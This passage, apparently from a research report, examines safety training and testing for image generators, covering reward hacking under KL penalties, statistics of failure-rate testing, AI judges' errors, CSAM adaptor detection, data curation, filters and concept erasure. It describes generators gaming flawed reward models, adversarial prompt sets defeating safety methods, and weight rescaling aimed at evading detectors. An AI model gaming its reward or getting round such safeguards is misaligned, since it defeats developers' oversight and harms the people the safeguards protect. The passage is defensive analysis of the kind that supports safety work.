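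$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose 10% of a base model's images are harmful and the reward model correctly scores them 0. Nearly all the rest are acceptable and score 1. But one image in 10,000 is a strange, useless picture that the reward model mistakenly scores 3. The formula gives these shares:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Harmful images | Strange images |
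|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 71% |

A strong penalty leaves most of the harmful images that training was meant to remove, while a weak one removes them but fills the output with strange images that were almost absent before. The best setting in the table still leaves about 2% of images bad. Correcting the reward model's mistake so that strange images scored 0 would help far more. A weight of 0.2 would then leave only 0.07% of images harmful and almost none strange.

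The penalty doesn't make the reward more accurate. In experiments by Gao's group, true quality depended only on the distance from the original model, however strong the penalty was, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The choice of anchor also matters. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that a diffusion model without classifier-free guidance is often a poor generator, so a strong penalty for departing from it can pull training towards bad pictures. The paper anchors to the guided version instead. For the bone marrow cells, Sun and colleagues anchored training to real images. This keeps the generator from drifting and avoids preserving its mistakes, but it requires enough good real images.

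### GARDO's selective penalty

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image, the program calculates what share of the batch it beats on the training reward. It then calculates the same share for two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, and subtracts their average:

$$U(x)=w(x)-\frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2}$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other two rewards, gets $U=0.70$. Only the images with the highest $U$, about 10% of the batch, receive the KL penalty, so the rest can move away from the reference model freely.

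GARDO also updates the reference. Whenever the generator has moved a set distance from it, or after a set number of steps, the current generator becomes the new reference. In theory, $k$ rounds of training with penalty weight $\beta$ lead to

$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\exp\!\big(k\,r(x)/\beta\big)$$

up to a constant, which is the same as a single round with the weaker penalty $\beta/k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such resets on language models and found that true quality ended up clearly higher than without them. The researchers think the path training takes explains the difference, since the formula doesn't. But resets also remove any fixed limit on how far the generator can drift from the base model.

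He and colleagues also change how GRPO scores images within a group. They no longer divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it magnifies meaningless differences: rewards of 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.806 produce the same normalised scores as 1, 2, 3 and 6. They also multiply the score of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar one in the group, which favours variety.

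They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval, the test of object counts, colours and positions:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 95% | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty on every image | 81% | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 95% | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the best GenEval result and avoided most of the damage to general quality, though its HPSv3 and PickScore scores both ended slightly below the base model's. The paper also reports gains on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise.

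A counting experiment shows how a penalty can preserve a base model's faults. The researchers trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects and also tested on prompts asking for ten.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 1% |
| GRPO, strong penalty ($\beta=0.04$) | 41% | 9% |
| GRPO, weak penalty ($\beta=0.01$) | 56% | 27% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 77% | 28% |
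| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

With a strong penalty, the generator still made many of its original counting errors. A medical generator that usually draws a rare cell wrongly could likewise keep making that mistake.

### What this means where labels are scarce

GARDO's main limitation, according to He and colleagues, is that it needs other reward models whose errors differ from those of the training reward. Many such models are freely available for everyday pictures, but there may be none for bone marrow cells, and an aesthetic predictor can't detect a misshapen nucleus. A hospital could train several reward models on its few labels, as Yoon and colleagues did for rare faults, but these models would probably all misjudge any kind of cell the labels don't cover. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) recommends a cautious reward that scores images lower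 when they are unlike the labelled ones. That would reduce reward hacking, but it would also penalise correct images of unfamiliar cells.

Collecting new labels during training addresses the cause more directly, because a person sees the strange images as they appear and can mark them as bad. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final quality by an amount proportional to $\log k$. Their calculation assumes the reward model is equally good in every round. With a fixed budget of 500 labels, eight rounds leave only about 62 for each, so a project would have to reuse its earlier labels and keep the task narrow.

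## How could anyone show that the trained model is safe?

A project that can get only 500 labels can't use them all for training, because it also needs labels on images not used in training to test the model. A convincing test can take far more labels than training did, especially if the model rarely fails.

### No failures in 500 images

Suppose every image has the same chance $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ images are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean test reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

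$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p)\approx-3\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a test on $n$ independent images finds no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests.

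| Clean images | Failure rate is below | A specialist's time at 30 seconds an image |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 4 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 hours |

The last test would need more than twice as many judgements as the whole ImageReward dataset. Yet a service that makes a million images a day would still produce ten harmful ones daily at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 6,000 at 0.6%. The limit rises if the test finds any failures. Finding one harmful image in 500 supports a rate below about 0.95%, and finding two supports a rate below about 1.3%.

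The rule also assumes that the images are independent, but images from the same prompt are not. If all the images for a prompt passed or failed together, 500 images from ten prompts would provide only as much evidence as ten independent images. HERO's safety test, for example, used 14 prompts. Testing several versions of a model also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A model with a failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing a 500-image test without a failure, so a developer who tests 14 such versions has about an even chance that at least one passes.

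A classifier can help people find harmful images with fewer labels, and the bias this introduces can be corrected. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Pinterest uses this approach to estimate what share of the content people view breaks the site's rules. The team samples suspicious items more often, then corrects for this by giving each one less weight in the estimate. Samples of the same size then contained 6 to 11 times as many violations.

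Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 of 100,000 generated images as suspicious, and a person labels 250 of those and 250 of the rest. Each labelled image from the suspicious group stands for 4 images, and each of the others stands for 396. If 50 of the labelled suspicious images are harmful and none of the other labelled images are, the estimate is 200 harmful images in total, or 0.2%. At that rate, an ordinary random sample of 500 would contain about one harmful image.

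This gives a much better estimate of the harm the classifier can recognise, but it does not reduce the upper limit on the harm it misses. The 250 clean images from the larger group support only the conclusion that less than 1.2% of that group is harmful, so it could still contain more than 1,000 harmful images.

### People who look for failures

A failure rate always depends on the prompts. If a share $\pi(c)$ of users' requests consists of prompt $c$, and the model fails on that prompt with probability $p(c)$, the overall rate is

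$$p=\sum_c \pi(c)\,p(c)$$

If a prompt always produces a harmful image but makes up only one request in a million, it adds 0.0001 percentage points to the average failure rate. Someone who wants that image can use the prompt for every request, which makes the failure rate 100% for them. A test on ordinary prompts therefore puts no upper bound on how often such a person can get harmful images.

An attacker can also succeed by repeating a prompt. If the prompt works only 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

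Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that measured failure rates can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. They tested safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a failure when NudeNet detected nudity. With RECE, the model failed on 6.0% of I2P's sexual prompts, but on 36.1% of one set of prompts designed to get past safeguards and 26.1% of another. SLD, which steers the model during generation, reduced failures on the I2P prompts from 34.3% to 20.8%. On one of the adversarial sets, the model failed 98.1% of the time with or without SLD.

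Another method, DES, failed on less than 3% of every set. That is far more reassuring than a low rate on I2P alone, but an attacker who knows about DES can look for prompts that defeat it. More generally, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) calls for measures of how thoroughly a test has covered the possible attacks, because without them nobody can say how confident to be that no successful attack remains.

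### What an automatic judge can add

An AI judge can check 300,000 images cheaply, but its errors matter more when harmful images are rare. Suppose 0.1% of images are harmful, and a judge catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 images, it flags

$$100\times0.95=95\ \text{harmful and}\ 99{,}900\times0.01=999\ \text{harmless}$$

If about 0.1% of images are failures and a safety check flags 1.09% of images, eleven times the true rate, only about 9% of its flags are right. Even if its false-alarm rate fell from about 1% to 0.1%, about half its flags would be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the instructions for their AI judge mainly to keep false alarms low.

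If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the estimate. Let $q$ be the share of images it flags, $s$ the share of harmful images it catches, and $f$ the share of harmless images it flags. Then $q=s\theta+f(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true failure rate, and so

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.01094-0.01}{0.95-0.01}=0.001$$

The difficulty is that $s$ and $f$ have to come from images that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the result. If the judge checks $n$ images, and people have labelled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful ones to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is about

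$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

More automatic judgements shrink only the first term. In the example, 1,000 labelled harmless images leave a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate itself. Reducing that to a third of the failure rate would take about 100,000 labelled images. People could reach the same precision by labelling a random sample of about 9,000 images themselves, so using the judge here requires more labels.

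Very small samples can produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items.

Having people check the flagged images is usually better. In the example, they would label 1,094 images and confirm that 95 are harmful, and dividing 95 by the catch rate of 95% gives the correct total of 100. False alarms then take time to check but don't distort the estimate. The estimate still depends on the catch rate, which can be very different for different kinds of harm.

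| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nudity detector, images from Stable Diffusion | missed 12% |
| Nudity detector, two other image collections | missed 21% and 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2, images that people had found harmful | called 55.5% safe |
| Five dedicated safety detectors, images that help people do harm | caught between 1.6% and 44% |

The figures for the nudity detector come from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025). The figures for ShieldGemma 2, a Google model for moderating images, come from *Going PLACES* (2026), which asked people in the Global South to find harmful outputs. Judges also differ in how much harm they find. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four judges on the same 7.94 million training images, and the share they flagged ranged from 1.2% to 12.8%.

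The last row of the table covers a newer kind of harm. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures that don't look shocking but help people do something dangerous or deceptive, such as a forged record or a cartoon poster with unsafe medical advice. Most safety detectors look for gore or nudity, so they miss these pictures.

A vision-language model caught many more harmful images with a detailed procedure than with a general safety policy. For each of five harmful purposes, it checked whether the image had relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the image helped someone cause it. It also checked for context that made the image harmless. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the procedure caught 90.8% of 500 harmful images, compared with 62.6% for the general policy.

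Neither version flagged any of 200 harmless images. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 0.1% of images were harmful, only about 6% of flagged images would be harmful.

It is also hard to interpret a result where the judge flags nothing. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful images, finding none in $n$ images supports a failure rate below about $3/(sn)$. For 300,000 images, that limit is about 1 in 95,000 if the judge catches 95% of harmful images, but only 1 in 1,600 if it catches 1.6%. If $s$ is unknown, the result sets no limit on the failure rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out for judges of text-based AI agents.

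Labels that measure a judge's errors could be reused for several generators, but only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats this as an assumption. Training a generator against the judge is likely to break it, because the harmful images the generator still produces would mostly be ones the judge misses.

### Safety training can damage ordinary pictures

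A model that draws nothing useful would pass any test for harmful images, so developers also check whether safety training has damaged its other abilities. They mostly use FID and the CLIP score, but Yousaf and colleagues found that a model can do well on both and still get the details wrong.

They used TIFA, a test with about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about them. For a prompt about three dogs, one question might be whether the picture contains dogs, and another how many there are. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the percentage of its answers that match the prompt.

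| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA | Average failure rate on five sets of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES has side effects that barely show up in the usual measures. Its FID is better than the base model's, and its CLIP score is only one point lower. But its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points, a relative drop of 6.2%, and on prompts about food it fell from 84.1 to 71.1. Its average on GenEval's tests of single objects, pairs, colours and counts fell from 60.8% to 56.7%.

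Yousaf and colleagues think this happens because of how DES and several similar methods retrain the network that turns prompts into embeddings. The retraining moves unsafe prompts near safe ones, but it also pushes harmless prompts closer together, which makes "two dogs" and "three dogs" harder to tell apart. They measure the spread of the embeddings as their average squared distance from the mean. With DES, it shrank to 80% of its original value overall and to 68% for food, the category with the largest loss.

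SAGE, the method the paper proposes, adds one penalty whenever the spread falls below the base model's and another that preserves the relations between similar prompts. It recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no loss of safety, which supports the paper's explanation.

These methods learned from pairs of safe and unsafe texts, not from human judgements of images. Most methods that use human feedback do not change the prompt network, so the same cause may not apply to them. But they often rely on the same two measures, so similar damage could go unnoticed. For a medical generator, the lost detail might be which lung contains the shadow, and a specialist would need to write questions that check such details.

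### Auditing a model without generating images

Most developers can't legally run any of these tests for child sexual abuse material. In July 2026, MIT announced a method that looks inside a model for signs that it can produce this material, without generating any images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, describes the method in detail.

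The method checks LoRA adaptors, the small files of weight changes that people share to specialise a generator. The program adds an adaptor to its base model, feeds in random noise without a prompt and runs the denoising steps. At each step, it records the activations $H$, which are the numbers that certain layers inside the network produce. It never converts the result into an image. With $m$ samples of noise $\nu_j$ and $T$ steps, it averages the records into one list of numbers for the adaptor:

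$$\Phi=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\nu_j)$$

A simple classifier then learns to tell from an adaptor's list whether the adaptor is harmless, for adult pornography, or for child abuse images. The researchers call this Gaussian probing, after the bell-curve noise. They had around 1,000 harmless and pornographic adaptors from the website CivitAI. Organisations with legal authority held the abuse adaptors, and the researchers never possessed them.

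The classifier caught every abuse adaptor. Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, MIT's announcement, describes this as 100 percent accuracy. The samples were small, however, and even a perfect result leaves room for a substantial miss rate:

| Base model | Abuse adaptors caught | Miss rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 15% |
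| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 74 of 74 | 4% |

The limits assume that future adaptors resemble the ones tested. Fewer than 1% of harmless adaptors were wrongly flagged on the first two base models, but 4.21% were on FLUX.1 dev. If one in 1,000 uploaded adaptors were made for abuse images, only about 2% of the flags would be correct at the FLUX.1 dev rate. A website could use the flags to decide which files to investigate, but not to accuse an uploader. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading their results as near-perfect detection in practice.

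Someone might try to evade Gaussian probing by rescaling an adaptor's weights. In tests on adaptors for adult pornography, rescaling hardly affected Gaussian probing but clearly weakened a classifier that took the weights directly as input. Other ways of hiding an adaptor's purpose still need testing, as do combinations of several adaptors.

The method detects whether someone specialised a model for abuse images. Its main limitation for a developer is that it doesn't measure whether, or how often, an ordinary base model can make them. A generator that learned about children and adult nudity separately might be able to combine the two without an adaptor trained for that purpose. The researchers hope to extend the method to base models, but for now it can't show that safety training has removed a model's ability to make these images.

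The UK's AI Security Institute has an even simpler approach, which doesn't run the model. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, take the update $\Delta W=BA$ in each layer and calculate the direction in which it changes the layer's output most strongly. They train a classifier on these directions, using harmless adaptors that draw the faces of children, youths or adults, so they need no abuse adaptors for training.

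The classifier distinguished the three ages almost perfectly and made no confident mistakes on 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects. It could usually still detect an adaptor's ability to generate children when a secret word in the prompt was needed to activate that ability. But age is only a stand-in for abusive content, and the researchers didn't test adaptors that combine children with sexual content. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method, but didn't disclose them. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 paper on image-abuse law, still lists detecting such abilities without generating images as an open problem.

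### How much evidence is enough?

A low failure rate on ordinary prompts is not enough to show that a model is safe when some images must never appear. Testing can reveal a dangerous model, but a clean result could realistically show only that skilled people with legal authority tried a stated range of attacks for a stated time and found nothing. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the attacks must include further fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues urge companies to bring in outside teams before release and share what they know about how offenders behave.

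A specialist tool can meet a much easier standard if an expert reviews every image before anyone uses it. What matters then is how many faulty images get past the expert. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned generator drew about 25% of its bone marrow cells wrongly. If a pathologist misses 5% of the faulty cells and accepts all the good ones, the share of faulty cells among those accepted is

$$\frac{0.25\times0.05}{0.25\times0.05+0.75}\approx1.6\%$$

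A few hundred labels are enough to check both the model's failure rate and the reviewer's miss rate. Judging 400 images is enough to estimate a failure rate of 25% to within about four percentage points. To test the reviewer, the hospital could mix in 100 images that other specialists have already rejected. If the reviewer catches them all, the miss rate is probably below 3%, and about 1% or less of the accepted cells would be faulty.

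The hospital would still need to check each cell type separately, because even if 25 images of a rare type are all correct, the failure rate for that type could be as high as 11%. It would also need to retest the reviewer from time to time, since people get tired and may start to trust the generator too much. If the hospital stops reviewing the images, perhaps because it needs 50,000 of them to train a classifier, about a quarter will be wrong again. It should then test the classifier on real cells from its own patients.

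## Would data curation, filters or concept removal do better?

Training on human feedback corrects a generator that has already learned to produce harmful images. A developer could instead keep those images out of the training data, block harmful outputs before anyone sees them, or edit the model's weights to remove a concept. All three methods could reduce the need for labels. A developer with a good classifier of harmful images can reuse it on any number of datasets and outputs, and removing a concept may need only its name. These methods also avoid reward hacking, because none of them trains the generator to raise a score.

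### Training on clean data

*No Safe Dose* directly tests data curation. The researchers collected 7.94 million synthetic pictures, made mostly with FLUX and Midjourney. An automatic safety classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them, or 96,000, as unsafe. The researchers then trained the same flow-matching generator from scratch several times, changing only the training pictures. For one version they removed every flagged picture, and for others they added duplicates of the flagged ones. They then used LlavaGuard to judge 10,000 pictures generated by each trained model.

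The test prompts were far from typical, since only 1,000 of the 10,000 were harmless. The other 9,000 were attempts to get an unsafe picture, with 1,000 for each of nine categories, including violence, nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
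| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of every model's pictures as unsafe, which the researchers put down to classifier error. So the 16.6% doesn't mean that an ordinary user gets an unsafe picture one time in six. Cleaning the data helped only against people who ask for harmful pictures. It didn't measurably reduce image quality, but the cleaned model still failed on 18.3% of the adversarial prompts.

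The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers mixed the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into one million pictures instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

Curation also worked better for some harms than for others. Between the cleanest and the dirtiest training set, nudity rose from 2.7% to 5.1% of all output. Weapons rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, even though they made up more than a third of the flagged training pictures. Hate and self-harm in the output showed no clear relation to the training data. A model probably needs examples of nudity to draw it well, but it can make a hateful picture by combining ordinary things.

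### Why clean data isn't enough

LlavaGuard might have missed many unsafe training pictures. To check, the researchers kept only pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data. The rate fell to 13.6%. Chance may explain part of that gain, because repeated runs of the ordinary cleaned model with different random seeds gave rates from 11.4% to 20.1%. The rate was 23.1% when the training data was real photographs from the web, also cleaned with LlavaGuard, instead of synthetic pictures.

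The researchers conclude that the generator can combine harmless things into a harmful picture. A model that has seen people, kitchen knives and red paint may be able to draw a stabbing. Whether the generator produces an unsafe picture also depends partly on chance. When the cleaned model ran each of 256 prompts 16 times, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and about 40% did on some attempts. For that last group, retrying makes an unsafe picture much more likely.

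Changing the network that turns prompts into embeddings helped more than the stricter filter. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, the rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so about five of the seven points come from SafeCLIP's safety training and the rest from the switch to CLIP. The SafeCLIP and CLIP figures are both for data that only LlavaGuard had cleaned. Nobody has yet combined SafeCLIP with the four-classifier filter, which might do better.

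All these rates depend on what the classifier is trained to label as harmful. The cleaned model's rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, though more unsafe training data led to more unsafe output on all four. The experiment also left out child sexual abuse material, which the researchers could not legally use for training or testing.

Curation helps even less with specialist images. Sun and colleagues trained their bone marrow generator only on images of real cells, none of which could be biologically wrong, and the pathologist still rejected 62% of the cells it generated.

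### Losing safety in later training

Companies usually train an image generator further before releasing it. In *No Safe Dose*, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers called safe. The cleaned model's rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. Every other model's rate rose too, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. Clean data still helped somewhat, but the gap in unsafe output between models trained on the cleanest and dirtiest of the large training sets shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

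SafeCLIP didn't prevent the loss. In a shorter comparison on 4,000 of the prompts, the model with SafeCLIP rose from 9.2% to 18.6%, and the model with the standard text network rose from 15.8% to 24.5%.

Fine-tuning on safe pictures made the model less safe, probably because it made the model better at drawing in general, including images it shouldn't produce. That would fit the paper's other finding that, across 17 downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe rate on these prompts rose by about six percentage points a year.

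If this explanation is right, training on human feedback about beauty or realism could also raise the failure rate. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning, so this is a guess, but a developer can easily guard against it by measuring the failure rate again after the last round of training and saving some of its safety labels for that round.

### A filter for images that few people may hold

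A filter checks the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on what the generator has learned. For most kinds of harm, a developer can train one on images that people have labelled. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hardly anyone may legally hold the images, and Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers that look for new material. Websites can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images (hash matching), but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file.

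On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model was built and how well it works, for its own CSAM image classifier. It is the first for any such classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). (ROOST makes free software for content moderation and worked with OpenAI on the launch.)

The labelled images came from past cases, so OpenAI did not have to generate new abuse images to train the classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data that NCMEC controls access to. Other organisations can apply to use the classifier free of charge, but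 they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

OpenAI tested the classifier on held-out images and on pictures users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, on the uploads, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new one would flag 520, so reviewers would have about half as many images to check and each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be right.

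Three companies tried the classifier before its release. At fal, which runs image generators for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. All these results come from OpenAI and its early partners, and the card calls for shared, independent tests.

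Its most serious known weakness is unequal detection. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so its miss rate was two and a half to four times as high for Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, but nobody can check because those companies publish no figures.

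ROOST lists further limits from the card. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The share of flags that are correct can also be much lower on a real service than in a test, because abusive images are much rarer on a real service.

Like steering, a filter protects only a hosted service. Stable Diffusion's makers released a safety checker with the model, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checker off. For models that people can download, *No Safe Dose* therefore favours changes made in training.

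### Forgetting a concept by its name

Concept removal changes the model's weights. *Erased but Recoverable* sorts the methods into three groups. In their basic form, these methods need a word for the unwanted concept but no human judgements.

One group trains the generator to react to the word in the wrong way. In ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a frozen copy of the base model predicts the noise once with the word $c$ and once without it. The copy in training then learns to answer the word with

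$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)\big)$$

The term in brackets is what the word adds to the picture. Subtracting it steers the picture away from the concept, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. If $\eta$ is zero, the word has no effect, which is the goal of the method Human Feedback Inversion uses for its last stage.

A second group, which includes MACE and Forget-Me-Not, changes the cross-attention layers so that the word loses its influence on the picture.

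Methods in the third group calculate the new weights directly. Cross-attention multiplies each word's embedding $e$ by a matrix $W$. UCE looks for the new matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i\|We_i-W_{\text{old}}\,e_i^*\|^2+\sum_j\|We_j-W_{\text{old}}\,e_j\|^2$$

The first sum makes each word to be removed act like a harmless substitute with embedding $e_i^*$. The second covers words that should keep their old effect. One formula gives the solution, so no training run or images are needed.

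Removing a concept by name is attractive where the images are illegal. A developer cannot legally generate CSAM, but it can legally remove "nudity" from a model this way, which weakens one of the two abilities that Thorn suggests testing for separately.

Removing a concept by name can leave some versions of it intact and damage other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that had lost "car" but could still draw a "red car". When the researchers removed "red car" instead, the model got worse at drawing red buses. They also found that attributes such as colour could end up on the wrong object. The usual tests missed these problems. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) likewise found that removal tied to particular prompts often fails when someone describes the concept in other words, and proposes using reference images as well as text.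 Reference images make the target clearer, but somebody has to obtain them, which is again a problem when the pictures are illegal or disturbing.

Removing a concept more thoroughly can ruin other pictures. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared several methods on how reliably they removed a concept (100% is complete removal) and on the CLIP score.

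| Generator | Method | Removal | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| | CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.6 |
| | STEREO | 96.3% | 24.7 |
| | SAeUron | 100% | 14.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 31.4% | 25.4 |
| | CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.8 |
| | ConceptPrune | 97.8% | 15.2 |
| | SalUn | 92.8% | 25.8 |

SAeUron removed the concepts completely, but its pictures had little to do with the prompts. CeFlune, the paper's own method, kept most of the CLIP score, but its removal was about 3% short of complete. The CLIP score may also overstate how well CeFlune preserved the model's abilities, since Yousaf and colleagues found that DES kept nearly all of its CLIP score while the model became worse at getting colours and numbers right.

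Durability is also a problem. *Erased but Recoverable* reports that most researchers test the edited model as it stands and pay little attention to how later fine-tuning changes it. This is a serious gap for published weights, since people download a generator largely to fine-tune it.

Removing concepts by name would not help a pathologist correct the bone marrow generator. The generator's vocabulary had no term for "a monocyte with the wrong nucleus", and removing "monocyte" would leave it unable to produce that cell type.

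### What each safeguard needs in labels

| Safeguard | New labels to build it into one more generator | Source of the standard | In published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | about 500 for one narrow fault, up to tens of thousands for a broad one | people who judge the pictures | stays, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Data curation | none | an existing safety classifier | stays, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
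| Filter on prompts or pictures | none | an existing classifier; for CSAM, images from past cases | users can leave it out |
| Concept removal by name | none | a word | stays, but fine-tuning can weaken it |

A method that relies on a safety classifier needs no new labels only once someone has trained the classifier. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their safety judges on 8,100 labelled images, about as many labels as HERO would use on 16 prompts. For a company with many products and a familiar kind of harm, such as nudity, the classifier is clearly the better choice. SafeDiffusion-R1 used only eight phrases for the same harm, though its reward also relied on a ready-made model.

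The advantage disappears for a new hate symbol that existing classifiers weren't trained on, because someone has to label examples whichever safeguard the developer chooses. But the same labels can be used for more than one safeguard. In the censored sampling experiments, the reward model for badly drawn bedrooms worked almost as well for filtering images as for steering the generator. A hospital could likewise use a pathologist's labels to filter out suspect images of cells without retraining its generator.

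No safeguard saves labels in the final test, because people have to judge just as many pictures however the developer made the model safe.

### How developers combine them

Companies that run their own image generators combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes safety classifiers that reduce harmful content in the training data. The safety system around the model builds on that of Images 2.0, which OpenAI says uses a monitor to check every prompt and uploaded image, block requests that break the rules, and check the finished picture before the user sees it. To detect child abuse images, OpenAI also compares images with fingerprints of known material and runs a classifier from Thorn on uploads. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6.

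Runway, which makes video and image generators, takes a similar approach. According to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, whether it shows minors or adults. Excluding sexual content showing adults makes sense if a generator can combine what it has learned about adults with what it has learned about minors. Before release, Runway tests its models as far as the law allows.

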